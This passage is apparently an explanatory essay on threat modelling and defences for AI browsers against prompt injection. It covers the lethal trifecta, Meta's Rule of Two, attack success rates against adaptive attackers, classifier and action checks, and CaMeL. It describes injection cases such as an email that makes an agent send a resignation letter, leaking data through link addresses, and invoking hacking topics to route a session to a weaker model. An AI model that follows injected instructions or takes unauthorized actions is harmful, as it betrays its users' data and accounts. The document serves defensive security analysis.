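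One of Schneier's readers, Clive Robinson, suggested that theorems such as Gödel's rule out any solution. Another, Keith Douglas, replied that a similar theorem rules out a perfect scanner for flaws in websites, but people still find imperfect scanners useful. A proof that no program can identify every attack would also still allow defences that work without identifying attacks.

Such defences limit what the agent can do if an attacker hijacks the model. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), for example, describes a way to enforce the policy outside the model and reports no remaining violations on its own benchmark. If that result holds against attackers who study the defence, enforcing the policy this way would block cross-site theft as a class, even though injected text could still manipulate the model. It wouldn't prevent false summaries or harm within a single site. For example,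 a malicious Instagram message could still make the agent leak other messages through Instagram's own chat.

Limits outside the model can also fail, as Comet's file block and Muse's monitor did. But programmers can repair these failures as they would other software bugs. Comet's file block seems to have depended on how an address was written. It could instead check where the address leads, as Perplexity's servers did against the AI intruder. Nobody knows of an equivalent repair for a model that misjudges whose instructions to follow.

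More successful attacks can't prove Schneier's claim, because the failure of every defence so far doesn't show that a better one is impossible. Herley's remedy for untestable claims is to say in advance what would count against them. The best evidence against Schneier's claim would be a model that does useful work on untrusted pages, and an explanation, as clear as the one for the length check, of why no text on those pages can turn it against its user. Weaker evidence would be an AI browser that withstood a year of attacks by skilled people who knew how its defences worked and stood to win a large reward. A perfect score against a fixed list of attacks would be very weak evidence, since an attacker can write one that isn't on the list. No AI browser has yet provided either of the first two kinds of evidence, so Schneier's claim holds for today's models if "no way" means no *known* way.

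## What the maxim changes in a threat model for AI browsers

Nobody knows how to block all prompt injection, so people who build or use AI browsers have to choose which attacks to block, which to limit and which to accept. They make those choices in a threat model. An engineer who follows the maxim will make some of them differently from one who ranks attacks by likelihood.

### How to build a threat model

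The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what we are working on, what can go wrong, what we will do about it, and whether we did a good enough job.

The designer first lists the assets, the things worth protecting, such as an inbox or a bank balance. A course chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison also has students identify the system's users, components and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is where data crosses from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. An AI browser has one between a stranger's web page and the language model that reads it.

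The designer next lists the entry points, where an attacker can supply input, and the adversaries who might do so. The designer then connects these into routes, which are chains of steps from an entry point to an asset. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* recommends studying whole chains because attackers can't reach some vulnerabilities until they have exploited others. For agents, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises tracing each path from untrusted text to a serious effect, then finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. A bank that asks for confirmation on the user's phone provides such a boundary, because the check still works even if an attacker has fooled the model.

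The designer can then block a route by removing one of its steps, limit it by reducing the harm it can do, or accept it. A designer who accepts a route should write down what would make them reconsider, such as a new feature or the first reported crime. NIST notes that any risk assessment is valid only for a limited time, because systems and threats change.

### Two ways to decide

Designers usually rate a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its harm. In NIST's version, an organization estimates the likelihood by combining the chance that someone starts an attack within a stated period with the chance that the attack then does harm. If an attack route has a 1% chance of costing $5,000 within a year, the designer counts it as a loss of $50 a year and spends no more than that to close it.

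An engineer who follows the maxim assumes that attackers will use every open route, instead of estimating how likely each attack is. This amounts to setting every likelihood to 1, so the engineer ranks threats by harm alone. According to SC Media, Microsoft's "bug bars" similarly rank problems by severity rather than likelihood.

The maxim is most useful when an attack surface is new. Atlas is little more than a year old, and EPSS has no score for an AI browser's general susceptibility to prompt injection. Suppose nobody has seen criminals use a certain route in its first twelve months. Even if the chance of exploitation were 22% each month, there would be about a 5% chance of no exploitation in that year (0.78¹²), and a 95% chance of exploitation in the next. So a year without observed attacks can't rule out that exploitation is almost certain soon, and it is even weaker evidence if some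 attacks go unnoticed.

Better data may be slow to arrive. Security agencies from five countries say in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) that threat intelligence about AI agents is still developing. Many tests of agents' security, they say, only partly capture real conditions, and small changes in wording can alter the results.

For deliberate attacks, NIST's guide bases likelihood on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting, and it uses historical data mainly for accidents. Attackers clearly have the capability to exploit AI browsers, since researchers have hijacked agents with a single comment. They clearly have the intent too, since phishing gangs already want the same accounts. Whether criminals will target AI browsers while ordinary phishing is still profitable is much harder to judge. A designer can use this kind of reasoning to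 show that a risk isn't negligible, but not to determine whether the chance is 0.02% or 2% a year.

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, generally distrusts such estimates. His *Risk Is Not a Hammer, and Most Hazards Aren't Nails* argues that framing security as risk creates more problems than it solves. With AI systems in particular, he worries that hurried teams will misjudge likelihood and never return to the threats they set aside. But he grants that risk reasoning matters for threats that engineering can't fully remove, and prompt injection is currently one of them.

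Taken literally, the maxim implies that an attack route that needs one posted comment is as likely to be used as one that needs a spy agency to break a bank's encryption. A designer can avoid this error by following Fred Schneider's advice and applying the maxim only to routes that the likely adversaries could use.

It also helps to calculate a break-even likelihood, which is the cost of a precaution divided by the harm it would prevent. The designer then only has to judge whether the true likelihood is above or below that figure.

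### An agent reads hotel reviews

Suppose a user logged in to their email and bank asks an AI browser whether guests find a certain hotel quiet. The agent opens a page of reviews.

The user's assets include private emails, accounts that can be accessed through email, money in the bank, and an honest answer about the hotel. An attacker could use the text of a review, a guest's photo, an advertisement or any page that a review links to. The hotel's owner might want a flattering summary. A fraudster might post one review to target every agent that reads it. The fraudster is a bigger worry than someone with a grudge against this user, who would have to guess which hotel the user was considering.

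Every route below starts with the agent following instructions in the page's text. The figures are invented and cover a year in which the user often gives the agent tasks like this one.

| What the hijacked agent does | Chance in a year | Harm | Chance × harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a false summary of the hotel | 5% | $100 | $5 |
| Sends phishing messages from the user's email | 1% | $300 | $3 |
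| Copies private emails to the attacker | 0.5% | $2,000 | $10 |
| Resets the password of another account and passes on the emailed code | 0.5% | $4,000 | $20 |
| Copies bank statements to the attacker | 0.2% | $1,000 | $2 |
| Pays the attacker from the bank account | 0.02% | $10,000 | $2 |

The password reset ranks first and the bank payment ties for last if we multiply chance by harm. If we rank by harm alone, the payment moves to first and the false summary is last.

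Some of the routes depend on each other. If the bank confirms payments with a code sent by email, the hijacked agent can read the code, so being logged in to email makes the bank login more dangerous. If the code goes to the user's phone instead, the agent can't complete the payment without the user's help.

Both methods lead to the same answer to the original question. The agent doesn't need any logins to find out whether a hotel is quiet, so the user could have it read the reviews in a separate window that isn't logged in to anything. Suppose this takes $5 worth of the user's time a year. The separate window blocks every route of attack except the false summary, which saves $37 a year by the first method and far more if every route is certain to be used.

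The advice differs if the user also wants the agent to find the travel dates in their email and check that their bank balance covers the room. The agent then needs both logins. The user could still block it from making payments, but making them by hand would take time worth $20 a year. Multiplying chance by harm gives an expected loss from payments of only $2 a year, so by that measure the user should allow them. An engineer who follows the maxim compares the $20 with the full $10,000 loss and blocks them.

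The break-even likelihood is 20/10,000, or 0.2%, which is ten times the guess in the table. Nobody could defend that guess to within a factor of ten. Suppose the user is 80% sure that it is right but sees a 20% chance that the true figure is 2%. The average is then about 0.42%, so the expected loss is about $42 a year and the precaution is worthwhile. The first method can therefore reach the same answer as the maxim if it properly accounts for how uncertain the likelihood is.

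The maxim works worst for the false summary. If summaries save the user $30 worth of time a year and a $100 loss is certain, the user should stop asking for them, which is an overreaction to an occasional noisy room. It would be better to limit the harm, for example by booking a refundable room and reading a few reviews before paying. If that cuts the loss to $10, the user can keep the summaries even on the maxim's assumption. By the first method, the user could accept the $5 risk without these precautions.

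The maxim is more useful for losses that are large or hard to reverse, because misjudging likelihood does little damage when the loss is small and the user can recover from it. In its guide, OpenAI similarly advises companies to focus on effects that an agent can complete before anyone else has to make a decision.

Theft is unlikely for any one user, but the maker of a browser with a million such users would expect an average of 200 thefts a year if each user's annual risk is 0.02%. At least one theft a year is almost certain unless a single campaign accounts for most of that risk.

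### The lethal trifecta

A designer who assumes that someone will hijack the agent has to ask what the hijacked agent could do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Trail of Bits' theft of private data from a logged-in site needed all three. The agent in the hotel example also has all three, with an inbox, a page of strangers' reviews, and a browser that can send data to any address.

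Willison forbids only the combination, so a designer can choose which part to give up:

- Without private data, the agent can read reviews and compare prices, but can't look up the user's travel dates.
- Without untrusted content, it can't read reviews, or most of the web.
- Without a way to send data out, it can summarize the reviews it has, but can't fill in a booking form or freely follow links.

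He doesn't trust filters to make the combination safe. In one of his *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he argues that if an attack has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker will find it. This argument applies the maxim to filters, and it is most convincing when attackers can try many times with little effort.

Willison thinks the route for sending data out is usually the easiest part to restrict without making the system much less useful. That is probably truer of a chat assistant than of a browser, whose main job is to visit pages. Some routes are also easy to miss. Willison describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images stored on an attacker's server, and when the user opened an email, the request for the image could give the attacker links for downloading the user's files.

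### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta concerns data theft, so it doesn't clearly cover an agent that cancels a booking or deletes files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last part to include any change the agent can make. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should do no more than two of the following in one session:

- process untrustworthy input
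- access sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the designer has to provide some other reliable check.

Meta's examples include two ways to handle a task like the hotel one. A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details would have to ask before every reservation or payment, and couldn't visit web addresses it had made up. A research assistant that can visit any site and fill in forms would run in an isolated browser without the user's logins. The research assistant would interrupt the user less often but couldn't personalize its answers.

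An agent's capabilities can also change partway through a task. It could read the reviews without any logins, permanently lose its ability to communicate with anyone but the user, and only then open the user's calendar. It could tell the user whether the trip fits, but the user would have to make the booking.

A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) overstates safety by labeling every combination of two properties "Safe". An agent with no access to private data can still post spam, and one that can't communicate externally can still give its user a false summary. Meta itself says the rule doesn't cover spam or misinformation and isn't sufficient protection.

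The rule also relies heavily on human approval, which Meta admits can fail when people confirm warnings blindly. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software developers, as Willison reports. During each session, the testers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative to human review. Coding sessions also involve many more requests than booking a hotel, and people may pay more attention to a rare request to spend their money. Still, designers should test human approval before relying on it as a barrier.

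### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its current task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example, as a violation, of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also recommend credentials that expire when the job is done.

Under least privilege, an agent answering the original hotel question can read the review site and little else. But if the user asks it to reply to an email using facts from the web, the task itself requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send a message. Least privilege would then permit the whole trifecta, so it can't replace the other two rules.

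Limiting an agent to the access each task needs is hard because someone has to define that access, and much of an AI browser's appeal is that the user can ask for almost anything. Logins make this harder because they normally give the agent all of the user's powers on a site, so the browser has to enforce any narrower limit itself.

Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at a stricter version in an online discussion. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A hotel guest has no right to open the user's inbox, so an agent that has read the guest's review shouldn't be able to either. This rule would stop the email and bank attacks in the table even if the model followed every instruction in the review. It would also stop the agent from using the user's accounts for anything legitimate until it restarted without the review in its context.

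### What the UK's cyber agency concluded

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Its technical director for platforms research, who signs himself David C, warned security professionals against a reassuring comparison between the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

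Because a language model has no such separation, David C thinks developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection in the same way. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He advises developers to assume that, in the worst case, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow, and to use ordinary software to constrain those tools. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

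The maxim can serve as a design rule. David C also makes a forecast based on the history of SQL injection. That attack was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and the attack is now rare. He fears a similar wave of attacks if developers build language models into most applications without accounting for prompt injection.

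That history supports the maxim for a widespread class of weakness, though not for every instance of it. It also suggests that the wave could last longer this time, because SQL injection had a complete fix that programmers only needed to adopt.

### Gartner's call for a ban

The same month, analysts at the research firm Gartner went further. Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote that companies' security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. They objected that the browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security.

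Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the dangers that concern Gartner. Some involve attackers, such as prompt injection and phishing sites that trick the browser into giving up credentials. Others can arise without an attacker, such as agents buying the wrong thing and employees having an agent complete their security training. So even a perfect defence against prompt injection wouldn't answer all of Gartner's objections.

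The ban's scope is also hard to define. Thurrott's *Gartner* reports that one of the two features Gartner uses to identify an AI browser is a sidebar that can summarize the current page. Chrome and Edge now have AI assistants too, so a company that applied the definition strictly might have to block or reconfigure the browsers its employees already use. Gartner advised people who do use a sidebar to keep highly sensitive data off the active tab, according to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*.

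### Official guidance in 2026

Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn its advice, but government agencies have recommended restrictions instead of a ban. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published guidance that covers AI agents in general and doesn't single out browsers. The agencies tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

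Their reasoning is close to the maxim. They say that until security practices, tests and standards mature, organizations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritize containment and the ability to undo mistakes over efficiency. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. By these standards, an agent could read hotel reviews in a logged-out window but shouldn't have free use of a company's email and bank accounts.

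Later advice has kept to this position. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organizations to continue adopting AI, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and minimum permissions. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions, the NCSC issued interim advice on agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommended isolated environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access.

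### The case against banning AI browsers

The assumption that an agent will be hijacked doesn't by itself justify banning it. If the agent has no logins and can't reach the company's network, an attacker who hijacks it gains very little. A ban makes more sense when a company can't keep the agent out of the company's accounts, or when those accounts are so valuable that even a small remaining risk is too much.

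Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban on AI browsers futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. A ban also sacrifices the time employees would save on harmless tasks. If some employees keep using the browsers secretly, the company can no longer choose the browsers' settings or watch for attacks.

Suppose 300 employees want an AI browser, and the company can offer a restricted one with a tenth of the usual risk. If all 300 use it, the total risk equals that of 30 people using an unrestricted browser. If the company bans AI browsers and 90 employees use unrestricted ones anyway, the risk is three times as high. The ban is safer only if fewer than one employee in ten ignores it.

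That share will vary a lot between companies. A bank that controls what runs on its laptops and refuses logins from other machines could keep it close to zero. A small firm whose staff read company email on their own computers probably couldn't, and would be safer offering a restricted browser that people are willing to use.

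## What defences achieve when attackers can keep trying

A company that offers its staff a restricted AI browser still needs to know how often attacks will get past the browser's defences. Testers usually measure this as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The same rate can mean different levels of protection, depending on who is attacking and how many attempts they get.

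### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose 1% of attempts work, and each attempt is independent of the others. If an attacker who wants one person's email sends them 100 malicious messages, and their agent reads them all, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, by the formula used earlier for monthly hazards. If another attacker posts a single comment that the agents of a million users read once each, each user has a 99% chance of escaping, but the attacker can expect about 10,000 hijacks.

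If a better defence cuts the rate to 0.1%, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 100 messages works, and the comment hijacks about 1,000 users. Each user is much safer, but posting a comment takes almost no effort, so 1,000 accounts may still make the attack worthwhile.

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent. The 10,000 figure is an average, so it doesn't need that assumption, but the users of a browser usually share one model, so the actual result could be all or nothing. If 1% of malicious texts worked on everybody and the rest worked on nobody, an attacker who posted one at random would have a 1% chance of hijacking all million users and a 99% chance of hijacking none. A sensible attacker would instead install the browser, try texts on their own account until one worked, and post only that one. This would take about 100 tests on average, and no victim would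 see the failures. Real models fall between full independence and this all-or-nothing case, because they choose their words partly at random and the same text can work on one run and fail on the next.

Repeated attempts against one user aren't independent either. Some tasks resist every version of an attack, so persistence helps attackers less than the formula implies. VentureBeat reports results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an agent that controls a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 95% by the 15th, but the measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced it to 57.1%, which is still more than three times the rate for a single attempt without them.

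An attacker who can keep trying can see what one text made the agent do and write a better one. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 argues that each attempt raises a real attacker's risk of being caught, and that real attackers don't know the exact setup they are attacking. The second argument is weaker for a browser that anyone can install, although an attacker still has to guess what the user will ask for.

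### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence can score well on a fixed list of attacks and still fail when attackers adapt to it. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its own rules). The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

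Anthropic cites the study in its 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model, and warns that fixed lists can create "a false sense of security". It now also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that learns from its own successes and failures. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then runs it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

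Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) compares this attacker with a stronger one that Gray Swan trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with and without "probes", classifiers that screen what the model reads.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
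| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

These are coding agents rather than browsers, but the comparison is still useful because only the attacker changed. In July, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.56% for Opus 5 on its 40-scenario coding test. By September the rate was 2.68%, probably in part because the new tests let an older model answer whenever a separate filter suspected a hacking request. Against the stronger attacker, less than six weeks after the 0.56% figure, it was 90.93%, with at least one successful attack in every scenario.

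Anthropic considers the stronger test "highly permissive" because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it later attacks. This is a fair reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but it doesn't justify going back to 0.56%, because that figure came from an attacker with the same advantage and less training.

### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can show a model many pages with injected instructions during training and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. The model then becomes less likely to obey such instructions, including some it has never seen. The training requires a supply of good attacks.

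In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker it had built, a language model that learns by trial and error to hijack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of what the agent would do and its reasoning at each step. The attacker then revises the draft, repeating the process several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

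One attack it found begins with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions, and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that its human testers had missed, and that some of its attacks steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

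OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. It didn't publish the attacks' success rates against the old and new versions, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. For its later models, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A benchmark by Gray Swan allows a rough comparison between companies. It uses attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked on several models, and estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. In the July edition, that chance was 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, it was 0.1% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The lowest chance within 15 attempts for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the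 others were between 24% and 53%.

The lead is large, and the Claude models were tested without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection. But the test uses a fixed list of attacks, which cover coding, tool use and screen control rather than browsers specifically. The scores also depend on the edition of the test. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks.

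The most detailed recent figures for browsers come from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Cowork, a product whose agent can use a browser. Each scenario put malicious text where the model was sure to read it and allowed 10 attempts. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, "auto mode", screens both what the model reads and what it tries to do.

| Test | Model | Success without safeguards | Success with auto mode |
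| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July, 129 scenarios | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| July, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| July, 129 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| September, 110 scenarios | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| September, 110 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| September, 110 scenarios | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| September, 110 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |

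The column without safeguards shows how much the models themselves differ. Opus 5 was far harder to hijack than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A more capable model isn't always more resistant. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than both Fable models, so a browser maker that upgrades to a more capable model could make its users easier to attack.

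The successes also cluster in a few scenarios. Fable 5.1's 2.64% comes from 29 successful attempts out of 1,100. If those successes had been independent, they would have been spread across about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but they occurred in only 10. An attacker who finds one of those 10 can expect to succeed repeatedly, but would gain little by trying again in any of the other 100.

Most of those 29 successes came through an older model. When a filter suspects that a request involves hacking or dangerous biology, Anthropic's system passes the session to an earlier Claude model. This happened in about 16% of attempts, which produced 21 of the 29 successes. Fable 5.1 handled the rest itself, and only about 0.9% of those attacks worked. Someone who knew this might mention hacking in an injection just to summon the weaker model. (On Gray Swan's benchmark, the switch to an older model made no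 clear difference.)

### Screening what the model reads

Classifiers such as Anthropic's probes can examine each page before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists a similar Microsoft product, Prompt Shields, alongside spotlighting, a technique that marks untrusted text so the model can tell it from the user's request.

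In the coding tests, probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. If a million agents each read a malicious comment once, the probes would therefore prevent about four-fifths of the expected hijacks. They would do almost nothing to stop a patient attacker who can make 200 attempts on the same agent unnoticed, because at least one attack still got through in all 40 scenarios.

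Probes helped less where the model was already hard to fool. They reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 only from 19.47% to 15.76%. In the September tests of agents that control a screen, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts with or without probes. This may be because attacks subtle enough to fool a resistant model are also hard for a classifier to detect. If so, multiplying the two layers' separate failure rates won't give their combined failure rate.

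Screening can also block harmless pages. A classifier that flags every sentence addressed to a reader would catch many injections, but it would also flag most recipes and instruction manuals. To keep the browser usable, the developer has to accept that the classifier will miss some attacks, and an adaptive attacker will look for the ones it misses.

Anthropic's browser defences have improved since 2025. Late that year, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each scenario. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the latest safeguards. The 2026 tests used a different attacker and different scenarios, so their results aren't directly comparable with these.

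### Checking what the agent is about to do

A check on the agent's actions can stop an attack that has already fooled the model. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action the model proposes and blocks those that look dangerous. An injected email might get past the probes and persuade the agent to forward the user's tax return, but the classifier could still stop the agent from sending it. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both layers independently.

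The extra layer helps only to the extent that it stops attacks the other layer misses. If probes miss 20% of attacks, the action check misses 10%, and their failures are independent, together they miss 2%. But if the probes also miss every attack that the action check misses, together they miss 10%. Anthropic's browser figures compare using auto mode with using no safeguards, so readers can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from each layer.

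The layers did very well together. In the July results, none of the attacks across 129 scenarios worked against Opus 5 with auto mode on, which led The Decoder to suggest that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Fable 5.1 also had a perfect score in September.

Even a perfect score in a test of this size is consistent with many hijacks in actual use. If the true success rate were 0.27%, 1,100 independent attempts would have about a 5% chance of producing no successes. At that rate, if a million users' agents each met one attack, 2,700 would be hijacked. Successes cluster within scenarios, so it is safer to count scenarios than attempts. By the same reasoning, 0 successes in 110 scenarios can't rule out that attacks work in as many as 2.7% of scenarios.

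The September attacks weren't adaptive either. Professional testers had written them against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic reused them on the newer ones, and nobody rewrote them to get past auto mode. In the coding tests, a better-trained attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%. The Decoder's suggestion therefore goes too far, because the browser results are strong evidence of protection against people who reuse known attacks but much weaker evidence of protection against people who study the product.

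Google described a different kind of check for Chrome's agent in December 2025. A second model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. This removes the most obvious way to fool both models with one injection.

The drawback is that the reviewer has less information. Suppose the user asks for a quiet hotel, and the agent proposes opening a link on a review site. That looks reasonable, but an attacker may have got the agent to put the user's private information into the link's address. The reviewer could look for suspicious addresses, but then it would be reading text an attacker had influenced. It would also have trouble detecting an attack like BioShocking, in which the user did ask the agent to play the game.

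### Asking the user

A browser can ask the user to approve a consequential action before taking it. Atlas does this for some purchases and emails. In OpenAI's example, a user who had asked for an out-of-office reply would have a good chance of noticing if the browser instead asked them to approve a resignation letter to the chief executive. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory approval for payments, the use of credentials, data exports and destructive operations.

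In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, 13.6% of developers refused a dangerous command. If browser users refused at the same rate, requiring their approval would reduce 10,000 hijacks to about 8,600.

An attacker can also look for an action that doesn't trigger a permission request, as Zenity did with Amazon's assistant. Some thefts involve only actions that would look harmless to a user. For example, an agent can leak a secret by opening a page, and a browser that asked for permission before opening every page would save its user very little time.

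Atlas also launched with Watch Mode, which helps keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025). This can help users who are willing to supervise, but many people use an agent so that they can do something else in the meantime, and a hijacked agent may need only a few seconds to do harm.

OpenAI also advises people to give narrow instructions. An injected instruction can more easily pass as part of a broad task, such as "Review my emails and take whatever action is needed." If the user asks only for a list of unread messages, the model or a reviewer can more easily notice that sending money is outside the request. OpenAI says narrow instructions make attacks harder but don't eliminate the risk.

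### Taking away logins and limiting sites

Atlas has a logged-out mode, which works like the separate window in the hotel example. An agent that has no access to the user's inbox can't copy it, however many times an attacker tries, unless the attacker also finds an ordinary software flaw.

Logged-out mode protects only the information it keeps from the agent. If the user types a home address into the request, a malicious page could still get the agent to pass it on. For tasks that need a login, OpenAI suggests logging the agent in only to the sites involved.

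A browser can also enforce such limits itself. Google's December 2025 design for Chrome sorts websites into those that the agent may read for the current task and those where it may also click and type. When the agent tries to add a site, a separate check decides whether the site is relevant, without seeing untrusted page content. An agent comparing hotels could then read the review site and fill in a form on the booking site, but a malicious review couldn't send the agent to the user's bank.

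Whether these limits work depends on which features they cover and what the check allows. Early in 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome's agent would read a frame from another site when it summarized a page. Either the limits didn't yet cover summaries or the check had allowed the frame.

Limiting which sites the agent can access also doesn't prevent harm within a single site, such as when an email makes the agent forward a Gmail user's private messages. To stop that, the browser would have to limit particular actions, for example by letting the agent write drafts but not send them.

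### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The most ambitious defences limit what untrusted text can influence, rather than relying on one model to resist every injection. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models and an ordinary program that sits between them and the user's accounts.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel's check-in time and email it to their sister. A planning model sees this request but never the hotel's page. It writes a short program that fetches the page, has a separate reading model extract the check-in time, looks up the sister's address in the user's contacts, and sends her the time. The reading model has no tools, so even if the page hijacks it completely, it can only return a wrong answer.

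CaMeL runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks the data against rules people wrote in advance. One rule might let text from a web page appear in the body of an email but not determine who receives it. If the page contains an instruction to send the user's contacts to an attacker, the instruction has no effect, because the planning model fixed the steps before CaMeL opened the page.

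Repeated attempts don't weaken this protection, because it doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack. It does make the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Microsoft's FIDES takes a related approach, labelling data by how secret and how trustworthy it is.

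Browsing is harder to protect this way than the tasks in AgentDojo. On an unfamiliar website, an agent often can't decide what to click until it sees the page, so the planning model can't write the whole program in advance. If the planning model looks at the page to fill in the missing steps, untrusted text influences the plan again. The user may also want the agent to follow a page's instructions, for example to complete a visa application. A strict version of CaMeL would refuse or keep asking the user to decide, and the user might start approving everything.

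The guarantees also cover only what the rules cover. A hotel could still lie about its check-in time, and the agent would send the false time to the user's sister. If a rule is too permissive, an attacker can use whatever it allows. But an engineer can read and correct a rule, which isn't possible with a model's tendency to act on a persuasive email.

### Patching a bug and fixing an injection

When a programmer adds the missing length check to the address book described earlier, the hazard from that flaw falls to zero on every phone that installs the update, though the address book may have other flaws.

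Fixing a prompt injection leaves in place the model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads. A maker can block the particular text that worked, or train the model against a thousand variations of it, but the next attacker writes something else that exploits the same tendency. The fix lowers the monthly chance of a hijack but doesn't bring it to zero, and the chance can rise again as attackers learn or when the maker switches to a less resistant model.

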